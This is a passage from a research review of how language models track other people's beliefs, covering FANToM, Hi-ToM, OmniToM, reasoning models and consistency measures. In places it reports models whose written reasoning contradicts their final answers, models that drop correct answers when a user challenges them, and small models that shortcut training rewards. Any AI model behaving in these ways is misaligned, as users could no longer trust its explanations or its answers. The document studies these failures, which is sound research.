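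How good a model looks also depends heavily on the choice of questions. On the belief questions alone, where guessing gives 50%, Lei and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 88.0% with chain-of-thought prompting, Gemini 3 Flash 83.0%, Qwen3.5-27B 81.5% and Gemma 4 68.8%. The June version of GPT-4 had already scored 80.6% on two-choice belief questions in 2023, so these questions alone would suggest only modest progress. SimToM, the perspective-taking method from the section on short stories, raised all four scores by between 2 and 7 points, so chain-of-thought prompting had left room for improvement. Without results from a plain prompt, though, the comparison doesn't show how much chain-of-thought prompting itself helped.

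On answerability and information access, Yi and colleagues report much lower averages with chain-of-thought prompting: 40.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 45.3% for GPT-4o and 46.4% for Kimi K2. With the program-checked record of states described earlier, all three reached 78% to 80%. These studies also lack a condition without reasoning. Yi and colleagues compare their averages with the human score of 87.5% as though it were an average over single questions, but it is the all-questions score. People's accuracy on each question type was above 90%.

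### The errors that remain

The two opposite mistakes seen in 2023 both appeared again in the 2026 rerun. In one conversation, Josue talks about how volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador changed his priorities. Nathaniel joins afterwards and describes his own experience. Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as if he had heard Josue's story, because Josue had told it to the group.

GPT-5.5 made the reverse mistake in a conversation about support networks. Tatianna joins and describes using her own difficulties to help others, and Jada praises her for turning a challenge into an opportunity. Cash hears this, but GPT-5.5 did not count it as enough to change his belief because he never says so himself. Models in the rerun often left people out of lists for this kind of reason. The same caution about evidence may explain why written steps led the 2023 models to leave out people who had been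 present, but nobody has tested this.

Even methods designed to track each person's perspective make errors about people who join a conversation late. Lei and colleagues built a system that reconstructs what each person has observed, and it raised GPT-5.4's score on the belief questions to 97.5%. (The section "Keeping a separate record of beliefs" covers how such methods extract who perceived what.) In many of the remaining errors, someone arrived near the end of a discussion and the model treated them as having heard all of it. The model also sometimes assumed that a newcomer knew about an earlier remark because a later one was related to it. Both cases are harder than Kailey's because the newcomer does hear something relevant, and the model has to work out how much.

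Some answers counted as errors are defensible. In one conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is present. Elena leaves, and later Nina arrives and announces that she is back. Collin greets her as Elena. The question is what Collin believes about Nina's knowledge of the tradition. According to the answer key, he believes she is unaware of it, because she was not there. The model answered that Collin believes she knows, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. That is arguably the better answer, because the question is about Collin's belief and his greeting suggests that this belief is wrong.

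The mix-up may come from how FANToM was made. In the template given to davinci-003, a new arrival "comes back after leaving the conversation", so someone who had never been there could announce a return. The rerun gives no count of such cases, so we don't know how much they lower the scores, but they suggest that a perfect score may not be the right target.

### Asking for everybody's beliefs

A list of who knows the dog's breed reveals more than a single belief question, but it still covers only a small part of what a model needs to track. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) asked models to write out the beliefs of everyone in a story. They used short stories from ToMBench, not conversations, but the results are relevant to the same problem.

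The test has 895 stories and 22,343 labelled beliefs, and it runs in two stages. In the first stage, the model lists the facts of the story and what each person believes, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. In the second, it receives a ready-made list and labels each belief in seven ways. The labels include whether the belief is true, how the person formed it, and whether the information is private, shared between some of the people, or public.

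In a variant of the Sally-Anne story, Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket after Bob leaves. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box, yet record that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob did not see her move it, so he should expect her to think it is in the box too. Asking only where Bob will look would not reveal this error.

In the first stage, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 score of 61.6 out of 100. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the reference beliefs and adds few others. Models were better at extracting plain facts than at identifying who believed them. In the second stage, the best overall accuracy was 86%, but accuracy in identifying who has access to the information was only 56% to 75%. Some models were also poor at telling whether a belief was stated outright or had to be inferred. Accuracy was slightly lower for first-order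 beliefs (72.2%) than for higher-order ones (75.3%), so deeper nesting was not the main problem here either.

Bawatneh and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is working out which facts each person knows and how those facts become beliefs. This agrees with the FANToM results, in which models were worse at listing everyone who knew something than at choosing between two possible beliefs. It also agrees with the short-story experiments, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo answered almost perfectly once people had picked out the events a character knew about.

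The exact scores are less reliable than the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and its lists scored only 72.9 against those people made by hand for 21 stories. A model could therefore lose points by listing beliefs that a person would accept. GPT-5 judged which beliefs matched, and replacing it with Llama 3.3 70B raised the models' scores by 14 to 19 points, although their ranking stayed much the same. The study did not compare results with and without reasoning, so it does not show whether written steps ease the difficulty it found.

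### Teams at work

FANToM's conversations are tidy and invented, but Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, used recordings of real people working in pairs. In each pair, a searcher walks through a building looking for coloured boxes while a director with a deliberately incomplete map guides the searcher by audio link. The researchers chose six dialogues, with 1,142 utterances in total, that had video from the searcher's headcam.

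Three models (o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma) read the transcripts and updated a record of each person's beliefs, goals and commitments after every utterance. Two people did the same from the transcripts alone. The researchers compared these records with one that people had made with the help of the video.

The clearest difference was in unsupported beliefs, which are plausible additions that the reference record neither confirms nor contradicts. Across the six dialogues, the human record contained 233, Gemma's 446, o3-mini's 645 and Claude's 1,510. For example, an entry might give the searcher a new goal when the video record shows no change. This failure differs from those in FANToM because the model adds a belief to the record instead of attributing existing information to the wrong person.

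But the human record had more discrepancies overall, with 1,578 compared with 1,265 each for o3-mini and Gemma. Many of the human record's discrepancies were what the researchers call belief contradictions, in which the searcher and director hold opposing beliefs about the same thing. These may not be mistakes, since one person can see the room and the other has a faulty map.

The scoring makes such comparisons even less reliable. Each model judged its own record, and Claude judged the human one. The researchers checked the judgements for the first dialogue by hand and found that 88% of the discrepancies o3-mini reported in its own record were real, compared with 73% for Claude. Claude's judgements of the human record were right only 52% of the time, so the total number of discrepancies reported for humans could be far too high.

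The study provides little evidence about the effect of reasoning. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz tried chain-of-thought prompts in early trials and chose other prompts that worked better, but they give no figures. One of the three models, o3-mini, is a reasoning model, but it differs from the other two in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of reasoning.

They also found no sign that discrepancies became more common later in a dialogue. We would expect such an increase if errors built up. However, their test used 519 observations, three times the 173 utterances in the first dialogue, so it may have covered little more than that dialogue. It also treated every position in the dialogue as a separate category, which makes a gradual increase hard to detect.

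## Self-contradiction: what is measured and what changes

If a model answers that Kailey doesn't know the breed of Linda's dog, and then lists her among the people who do, at least one of its answers is wrong. We can tell this without an answer key, which is one reason researchers measure self-contradiction as well as accuracy. They measure it in three ways, and written reasoning can improve results on one measure while making them worse on another.

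| What disagrees | Example |
|---|---|
| Answers to equivalent questions | The model answers that Kailey doesn't know the breed, but includes her in a list of those who know it |
| A reasoning trace and its own answer | The trace concludes that Sally still believes the marble is in the basket, but the answer is "the box" |
| Answers before and after a challenge | The model answers "the basket", the user asks "Are you sure?", and the model switches to "the box" |

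### Several answers about one person

Of the studies in this section, only FANToM measures self-contradiction on belief questions with and without written reasoning. For each character in a conversation, Kim and colleagues checked whether a model's answers about who could answer the factual question agreed with its answers about who had the information. They also counted the characters for whom the model got every question right, including the belief questions. The table gives both results as percentages for models from 2022 and 2023.

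| Model | Consistent, plain | Consistent, with steps | All correct, plain | All correct, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June) | 66.8 | 73.4 | 53.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4 (October) | 62.2 | 66.9 | 48.7 | 51.2 |
| davinci-003 | 55.2 | 58.4 | 33.1 | 35.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 19.1 | 27.4 | 10.7 | 16.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.6 | 44.9 | 35.0 | 31.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.1 | 41.9 | 27.8 | 26.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 43.3 | 24.3 | 27.1 | 15.2 |

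With step-by-step reasoning, the share of characters about whom the June version of GPT-4 contradicted itself fell by a fifth, from 33.2% to 26.6%. For Llama-2, the share rose by a third, from 56.7% to 75.7%. Because the effect differs between models, a claim that chain-of-thought prompting reduces self-contradiction needs to specify the model.

A model can become less consistent as it becomes more accurate. For example, if a model wrongly credits Kailey with knowledge in every answer and writing out steps corrects only its lists, the lists will contradict its other answers. This can't be the whole explanation for the three models that became less consistent, because they also got everything right about fewer characters.

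Only the answerability questions require the model to find the breed itself, so a model that correctly tracks who was in the room may also contradict itself because it misreads the conversation.

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding test of whether answers fit together. Jason stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The researchers told GPT-4o what Jason likes and what he believes is in each container, then asked which one he would open. In other questions, they told it which one he opened and asked what he believes or likes.

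If Jason walks to the basket, GPT-4o might infer that he dislikes apples and believes the box contains only apples. If the researchers then tell it that Jason has that belief and that dislike, it should predict that he will walk to the basket. A model with a very strange theory of human behaviour could pass this test, as long as it used the same theory in both directions. GPT-4o often failed, both in this story and in a logically identical one about choosing between two films. Its inferences about beliefs were fairly similar across the two stories (a correlation of 0.78), but its inferences about desires were not (0.18). The researchers did not test written reasoning.

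Newer models still show similar mismatches. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested 12 models on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe it is", which could be true but would be odd to assert. Each model had to judge which sentences it could say in a given state of knowledge and, separately, what state a speaker of each sentence could be in. The models largely recognised that such sentences are odd, but they did not judge other speakers by what they themselves would say. In *CoMMET* (2026), most errors on a second-order story came at the final question, which asks why a character is surprised or confused. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro made this error, so correct answers about a story don't guarantee a correct explanation of it.

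Models contradict themselves much less often when a question is simply reworded. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave five recent models ten moral dilemmas, each in two wordings. Every model reached the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning. This left almost no room for reasoning to improve consistency, and ten pairs are too few to detect a small effect.

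### Reasoning that doesn't match the answer

*Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (Liu, Sanyal and colleagues, 2023) compared models' reasoning with their answers to questions about pronouns. In one example, a cleaner gets mad at a farmer "because she brought lots of dirt". The model's reasoning first stated that the farmer had brought the dirt, but then concluded that "she" was the cleaner.

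The researchers tested three models on 50 questions from each of three datasets and labelled the replies by hand. The models always wrote out their reasoning, either before or after the answer. Reasoning that comes after an answer can't have influenced it, so comparing the two orders is a fair test of whether reasoning first helps, although it doesn't show how either order compares with no reasoning at all. The table shows the average percentage of replies they labelled self-contradictory.

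| Model | Worked examples | Answer first | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | None | 39 | 30 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Six | 25 | 27 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 38 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | Six | 34 | 35 |
| Claude 3 Opus | None | 9 | 30 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Six | 5 | 6 |

Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect on the self-contradiction rate. Across the 18 comparisons behind these averages, the rate fell in seven, rose in nine and stayed the same in two. The largest change was for Claude 3 Opus on one dataset without worked examples. The rate rose from 10% to 64%, while accuracy rose from 78% to 90%. Only 10% of its answers were wrong, so at least 54% of its replies must have combined a correct answer with reasoning that the researchers considered faulty.

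Faulty reasoning is not always self-contradictory, but Liu and colleagues count three things as self-contradiction: correct reasoning with a wrong answer, wrong reasoning with a correct answer, and reasoning that contradicts itself. In a larger set of 353 questions, they labelled 129 of GPT-3.5-Turbo's replies self-contradictory. About two thirds of these begged the question by assuming the answer the reasoning was meant to support. Such reasoning is poor, but it agrees with the answer. Excluding every case of wrong reasoning with a correct answer leaves about 33 replies, which lowers the rate from 37% to 9%. For Mistral 7B, the same calculation gives about 32%.

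Automatic checking did not work well either. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.52 at detecting these cases in GPT-3.5-Turbo's replies, compared with 0.67 for four student volunteers on a sample. Since people scored only 0.67, the labels may be hard to apply.

The evidence on belief tracking is thinner. On the altered stories, Nickel and colleagues found only a moderate link between correct traces and correct answers. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) describes one failure in a simulated false-belief task, where the model's chain of thought included a character's belief but its summary of events left it out. This single example can't show how common such omissions are.

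### Asking again

In *Ask Again, Then Fail* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the researchers put questions to a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo and challenged it whenever it answered correctly. They might ask "Are you sure?", disagree, or suggest a wrong answer. Their main measure is the share of initial accuracy that the model loses:

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before.

They then tried adding "Let's think step by step" to the first question, to the challenge, or to both. For comparison, they tried "This is very important to my career", which adds pressure without asking for reasoning. The table shows the percentage of initial accuracy lost on yes-or-no questions that require several inferences (StrategyQA), coin-flip problems and arithmetic (MultiArith).

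| Added sentence | StrategyQA | Coin flips | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 94.1 | 66.7 |
| "Career", in both places | 59.5 | 87.5 | 30.0 |
| "Step by step", first question only | 33.2 | 66.0 | 45.1 |
| "Step by step", challenge only | 25.0 | 77.3 | 8.3 |
| "Step by step", in both places | 24.1 | 57.7 | 7.9 |

This is good evidence that written reasoning can make a model's answers more stable on inference tasks, though none of the questions is about beliefs. On StrategyQA, the step-by-step instruction cut the loss by more than half, and the career sentence did not help. On arithmetic, the career sentence alone accounts for much of the improvement. Xie and colleagues report that, with the step-by-step instruction, the model often worked through the question again instead of immediately admitting a mistake.

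On StrategyQA, answers were more stable when the instruction was in both places, but the published averages imply that initial accuracy fell from about 67% to 57%. Accuracy after the challenge rose from about 30% to 43%.

A newer experiment shows that the choice of measure can change the conclusion. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, with its thinking mode on and off. They asked it 700 general-knowledge questions and challenged it eight times on each, for example by expressing doubt or claiming that experts disagreed. The model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 30.1% of the time with thinking off and 12.0% of the time with thinking on.

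However, in about half of the remaining switches, the trace still ended with the original answer. In one case, after the user asked "Are you sure?", the model worked through the question again in its trace and reached option C, but then answered D. With thinking off, the written reasoning supported the correct answer in only 13% of switches.

Thinking made the model much less likely to change its answer, but slightly more likely to contradict its own trace. The reported counts imply that the trace contradicted the answer in about 34 switches with thinking on and 23 with it off. The other switches, in which the reasoning no longer supported the correct answer, fell from about 156 with thinking off to 33 with it on. The percentages make the increase in contradictions look large because there were far fewer switches in total with thinking on.

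Li and colleagues tried to fix self-contradictions by rewriting the answer to match the trace, but accuracy fell by 2.6 points. Traces written under pressure often mention both the user's wrong suggestion and the right answer, so the rewritten answer could match either.

A model can also be right to change its answer. In a story that de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) use in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With thinking off, Claude first answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked "Why?", it corrected itself, noting that Jake had put the toys there. A measure that counts every change as a failure would penalise this correction. Xie and colleagues avoid this by challenging only correct answers in their main test. When they challenged wrong answers on StrategyQA,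 GPT-3.5-Turbo corrected about 27% of them.

### Consistent and wrong

A model could treat everyone in a conversation as knowing everything. It would list Linda, David, Sally and Kailey as knowing the breed, answer "yes" when asked whether each of them knows it, and answer that Kailey thinks the dog is a golden retriever. These answers never contradict each other, so the model's consistency would be 100%. It would be right about three of the four people, but its all-questions score would be zero because it would always be wrong about Kailey.

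The opposite habit, a bias towards "she doesn't know", is just as consistent. De Haan and colleagues reprint results in which o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024, answered 100% of false-belief questions correctly on reworded ToMi stories but only 36% of true-belief questions. That pattern fits such a bias, and asking several versions of the false-belief question would not expose it. (The section "Longer reasoning: models trained to think before answering" covers these models' results.)

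Self-contradiction sets a minimum on the number of errors. The June version of GPT-4, reasoning step by step, contradicted itself about 26.6% of FANToM's characters, so it must have made at least one mistake about each of them. It made a mistake about 40.8% in total. For the other roughly 14% of characters, its answers on access to information agreed with each other, but either those answers or its answers about beliefs were wrong, so a consistency check alone would have missed these errors.

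### What a majority vote does

Models can also give different answers to the same question when nobody challenges them, because they usually choose words partly at random. On the commonsense questions in *BrainBench* (2026), models' consistency scores averaged 10.3 points below their accuracy. Even the most consistent model, Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking on, scored 80.3% on accuracy and 74.0% on consistency.

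A common remedy is majority voting. The model writes many traces for the same question, and a program returns the most frequent answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each trace is independently right with probability *p*. The table shows the results of voting with 101 traces.

| | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one trace | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy of the vote | 98% | 2% |
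| Chance that two single traces agree | 52% | 52% |
| Chance that two votes agree | 96% | 96% |

Voting makes the model look equally reliable in both cases, but in the second case it turns an answer that was sometimes right into one that is almost always wrong. This matters for belief tracking because errors there are often systematic. If most traces conclude that Sally will look in the box, where the marble was moved without her knowledge, sampling more traces makes the vote more likely to return that wrong answer.

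Comparing different modes of the same model has a similar weakness. *Thinking with Nothinking Calibration* (2025) describes a method that generates one answer with thinking and one without, accepts the answer if the two match, and otherwise has the model think again. The method accepts some wrong answers because both modes sometimes give the same wrong answer.

Voting also doesn't make answers to different questions agree. If 60 of 100 traces end with the answer that Kailey doesn't know the breed, the vote returns "no". If 55 of 100 traces on the list question include her, the vote returns a list with her name on it. The two answers still contradict each other, but each looks more authoritative because it won a vote. Counting answers also doesn't show whether each one followed from its trace. Reporting the 60 to 40 split with the winning answer would at least show the disagreement.

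## Longer reasoning: models trained to think before answering

A reasoning model uses extra computation to produce one long trace, in which it can check and revise earlier steps, rather than the many separate traces used in majority voting. This has worked very well in mathematics, but the evidence for belief tracking is conflicting. Much of the conflict concerns Hi-ToM, a test that nests beliefs more deeply than the others described so far.

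### Five people and four levels of nesting

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used a script to generate stories in which five people enter a room, may each move an object, and leave one at a time. A story has one to three such chapters and about 26 lines. Each story comes with five questions, from order zero ("Where is the carrot really?") to order four ("Where does Charlotte think Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is?"). Each question has 15 answer options, so random guessing would be correct less than 7% of the time.

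In half of the stories, people also make false statements after leaving the room. A note in the prompt explains how listeners react: they tend to trust a speaker who left later than they did, since that person may know more. In one example, a pear starts in a red chest. Emma moves it to a blue suitcase and leaves, followed by Charlotte and Benjamin. Aiden moves it to a blue crate and leaves. Isabella moves it back to the red chest and leaves last. Aiden then announces to everyone that the pear is in a blue drawer. The rules give these answers:

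| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the pear really? | Red chest | Isabella moved it last |
| Where does Aiden think it is? | Blue crate | He missed Isabella's move, and his own lie doesn't change his belief |
| Where does Charlotte think it is? | Blue drawer | Aiden left after her, so she trusts him |
| Where does Isabella think it is? | Red chest | Aiden left before her, so she ignores him |

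Some second-order questions are less clear, such as where Aiden thinks Isabella thinks the pear is. Under the paper's rule that speakers believe all their listeners trust them, the answer is the blue drawer. But the note in its sample prompt omits this rule and says that everyone knows the order in which people left. Based on that note, Aiden should expect Isabella to ignore him, and "the blue crate" is a reasonable answer.

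He and colleagues tested four models from 2023 with and without asking them to think step by step. Accuracy rose from 58.1% to 59.9% for GPT-4, from 45.7% to 46.3% for Claude-instant and from 27.5% to 35.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. It fell from 33.3% to 31.0% for the open model Guanaco. The researchers suggest that a false statement can cause an error in one step, which then leads to more errors.

However, their sample step-by-step prompt also contains the instruction "Provide the answer first, and then explain it." If all the prompts had this wording, the steps came too late to affect the answers, and we can learn almost nothing about reasoning before answering from the small gains.

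*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) later used the same test and found that chain-of-thought prompting helped a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, only with first- and second-order questions. Accuracy rose from 49.2% to 65.8% on first-order questions and from 41.7% to 48.3% on second-order ones. It fell from 35.8% to 29.2% on third-order questions and hardly changed on fourth-order ones.

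One common error is to answer a simpler question than the one in the prompt. Yinghui He and colleagues found that GPT-4's fourth-order answer matched its first-order answer 59.8% of the time, while the correct answers to the two questions matched 22.2% of the time.

### Nine models on three tests

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four ordinary ones, all from 2024 or 2025. The tests were Hi-ToM, the conversations in ToMATO and the short stories in ToMBench. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the ordinary model first in each pair.

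| Pair | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

The reasoning model did better in every pair on ToMBench and worse in every pair on ToMATO. The Qwen3 rows are the best controlled because they compare the same parameters with thinking on and off, but on Hi-ToM, thinking raised the score in one row and lowered it in another.

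DeepSeek-R1 did worse than V3 on Hi-ToM's deeper questions. It beat V3 on first-order questions, 76.2% to 65.0%, but scored only 19.6% on fourth-order ones, where V3 scored 60.8%. Its incorrect responses also tended to be very long, mostly between 8,000 and 10,000 characters.

Gong and colleagues then varied the amount of reasoning directly. OpenAI lets users adjust how much hidden reasoning o3 does. On Hi-ToM, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest setting to 69.3% at the highest, while on the other two tests the setting made almost no difference. With Qwen3, the researchers could stop the reasoning trace after a fixed number of tokens and make the model answer. Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% on Hi-ToM when stopped at 1,500 tokens, compared with 55.8% with thinking off and 48.1% with unrestricted thinking.

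The answer options also affected scores. When the researchers removed them and asked for the container's name, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with thinking on but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% with thinking off. In the traces, the reasoning models often jumped between options and looked for a reason to accept one, instead of working out where the object was and then finding that container in the list.

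A plain chain-of-thought prompt improved the ordinary models' scores on Hi-ToM. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 66.5% to 72.3%, and Qwen3-32B with thinking off rose from 52.5% to 64.7%. The researchers conclude that a moderate amount of reasoning works best. The starting scores are three and six points lower than in the main comparison, and the researchers don't explain why. The ordinary models may already have been writing some steps in the main comparison, since the Hi-ToM prompt in the appendix asks for a step-by-step analysis before the answer.

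### Two ways to stop overthinking

The paper also tests two remedies. The first, Slow-to-Fast, acts when the model is about to write "wait" for the third time, a word reasoning models often use before rechecking something. A program replaces the word with a sentence telling the model to choose an answer by intuition. This raised the Hi-ToM scores of all five open reasoning models tested, by between 0.2 and 13 points. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces gained the most, rising from 57.1% to 70.1%. On ToMBench, four of the five scores changed by less than half a point and the other fell by almost three points.

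The second remedy, Think-to-Match, also hides the answer options until the model has finished thinking. It helped on Hi-ToM but not on the other two tests, whose questions are more open-ended. One ToMBench question asks why Xiao Hong smiles at Xiao Fang while they watch other children play. Without the options, a model considered that the smile might be a signal to go to the park, which was not one of the four. On Hi-ToM, the right answer is always a container named in the story, so a model can find it without seeing the options.

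Gong and colleagues take all this as evidence that long deliberation harms reasoning about minds. They argue that extra thinking about a social question adds noise and can overwrite a correct first intuition, whereas checkable intermediate results can keep a long mathematical argument on course.

### Unfinished answers as another explanation

Some of DeepSeek-R1's errors may have occurred because the model reached an output limit before it gave an answer, rather than because it misjudged beliefs. The paper reports a maximum output length of 2,048 tokens for every model on which the researchers could adjust this setting. At four to five characters per token, that is about 8,200 to 10,200 characters, almost exactly the range where DeepSeek-R1's errors cluster.

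This would account for several of the other results too:

- Deeper questions lead to longer traces, so more of them would hit the limit.
- Stopping the trace early and forcing an answer would rescue replies that otherwise had none. Slow-to-Fast does the same.
- A model that doesn't have to consider 15 options may finish sooner, so removing them would help reasoning models but not ordinary ones.
- If the limit also covered o3's hidden reasoning, the highest effort setting would use it up most often.

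The strongest hint comes from the experiment with forced answers, in which Qwen3-32B did best on Hi-ToM when the researchers stopped its thinking at 2,000 tokens. If the normal limit was 2,048 tokens, this cutoff barely shortened the reasoning, and the main change was that the model always answered.

Truncation remains a possible explanation. The appendix describes five kinds of reasoning error and shows how response lengths vary, but it doesn't mention truncation or report how many replies lacked a final answer. That count, or a rerun with a much higher length limit, would settle the question. Truncation is less likely to explain the losses on ToMATO, where the link between length and error was weaker. It also can't explain why models searched through the options in some traces, although it may have made that searching look more harmful than it was.

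Even if the Hi-ToM losses are real, thinking also corrected some answers. Of 240 fourth-order questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly in both modes, 49 only with thinking on, and 39 only with thinking off. A perfect method for choosing between the modes would score 61%, compared with 45% with thinking always on. Nobody has such a method, and agreement between the modes doesn't guarantee a correct answer, as the previous section explained.

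### Altered stories with thinking on and off

De Haan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in January 2026. They tested Claude with thinking on and off, along with GPT-5 at high effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini. In both modes, Claude got full marks on first- and second-order Sally-Anne stories and had the same average on stories about lies, jokes, sarcasm and bluffing. On longer stories with up to five levels of mental states, it scored 100% with thinking and about 92% without.

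The clearest difference was on new versions of Ullman's altered stories, which the researchers rewrote in case the models had seen the originals in training. The test has 14 questions, and graders could give half marks, for instance when a model corrected itself when asked to explain its answer. Claude scored 10 out of 14 with thinking and 7 without. The whole difference comes from six questions on which it went from half marks to full marks, so the evidence is encouraging but very limited.

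Thinking didn't help with two of the alterations, the transparent container and the object placed on something instead of in it. Claude scored zero on both, with and without thinking. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini also scored zero on both, and GPT-5 got only half marks on the transparent container. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is out. Claude's reasoning followed every event, described the story as "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. It left out that Adu could see where the flower was as soon as he came in. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the model would need to picture the scene. In Nickel and colleagues' study, written steps didn't help the older open models with this alteration either.

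The researchers argue that training models to reason makes them more robust but doesn't give them new abilities. By robust, they mean that the models find a solution more reliably when the wording is distracting. Their experiments are consistent with this view but can't establish it, because Claude with thinking off is not the same as Claude before reasoning training, and the researchers had no access to the earlier model.

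Their finding and the Hi-ToM results can both be right. In the altered stories, a typical mistake is to complete a familiar plot too quickly, and a few lines of checking are enough to correct it, as with Jake's shoe box in the previous section. In a Hi-ToM question, the model must combine many events with an unusual set of rules about trust, then choose from 15 options. It has to write much more, so it is more likely to make a mistake or, perhaps, run out of space.

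### Effort changes which mistakes a model makes

De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from Kim and colleagues' 2025 study, which tested early reasoning models on FANToM's conversations and on reworded ToMi stories. The table also repeats the earlier scores for GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting. All figures are percentages.

| Model | FANToM, all-questions score | ToMi, false belief | ToMi, true belief |
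|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 11.1 | 38.5 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o, with steps | 40.7 | 76.0 | 58.0 |
| o1, low effort | 28.3 | 98.5 | 37.0 |
| o1, medium effort | 30.2 | 96.0 | 45.5 |
| o1, high effort | 37.9 | 97.0 | 49.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 0.0 | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 1.9 | 90.5 | 38.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1.9 | 99.5 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.9 | 77.0 | 59.5 |

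More reasoning effort raised o1's FANToM score by almost ten points. On ToMi, o1 gained 12 points on true beliefs and lost less than two on false ones. With more effort, o3-mini gained a lot on false beliefs but lost just as much on true ones, so its average stayed at 64%. This shift looks like the bias towards "she doesn't know" described in the section on conversations.

De Haan and colleagues point to FANToM as the test on which reasoning models had the largest advantage. That holds against ordinary models with a plain prompt. But GPT-4o with "let's think step by step" did about as well as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, so on this test a single sentence was worth roughly as much as reasoning training. (Kim and colleagues' own method, which keeps several hypotheses about each person's beliefs, belongs to "Keeping a separate record of beliefs".)

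### Rewarding correct answers about beliefs

Developers train reasoning models mostly on mathematics and code. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of training to belief questions. They trained small Qwen2.5 models with the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 and similar rewards. The 3,200 training questions came from Hi-ToM-style stories up to the third order and from ExploreToM, a collection of stories that a search program makes deliberately difficult.

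For comparison, they also trained each model by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the correct answers without practicing reasoning. The table shows percent accuracy on 600 fourth-order questions, a higher order than any in training.

| Model size | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After training on answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
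| 1.5 billion | 25.2 | 89.3 | 86.2 |
| 3 billion | 27.5 | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| 7 billion | 28.8 | 82.8 | 94.0 |
| 7 billion, long-context version | 17.8 | 94.5 | 93.7 |

DeepSeek-V3 scored 58.7% and GPT-4o 46.2% on the same questions. A model with half a billion parameters is unlikely to have really become better than either at tracking nested beliefs.

The traces give further reason for doubt. As the 1.5-billion-parameter model's Hi-ToM accuracy rose from 40.7% to 79.2%, its responses became 88% shorter. The two smallest models often just repeated the answer or copied the structure of the prompt. Lu and colleagues call this reasoning collapse. By contrast, when DeepSeek-AI trained R1, the model's traces grew longer as it improved.

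The 7-billion-parameter models kept writing full traces, and the long-context version's traces explicitly tracked who knew what. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rate traces from 0 to 1 for coherence and agreement with the story. The long-context model's rating rose from 0.515 to 0.717. Higher ratings didn't mean higher accuracy, since DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rating, 0.826, but answered far fewer questions correctly than the long-context model.

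GPT-4o-mini was also given the traces and asked the same questions. Its accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8% with the long-context model's traces, and to 77.3% when the concluding sentence was removed. With the 3-billion-parameter model's traces, its accuracy was 76.2%, and 55.8% without the concluding sentence. This suggests that the long-context model's steps contain useful information. But an answer can also appear earlier in a trace, so GPT-4o-mini may still have copied some answers after the last sentence was removed.

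### A shortcut that works better on harder questions

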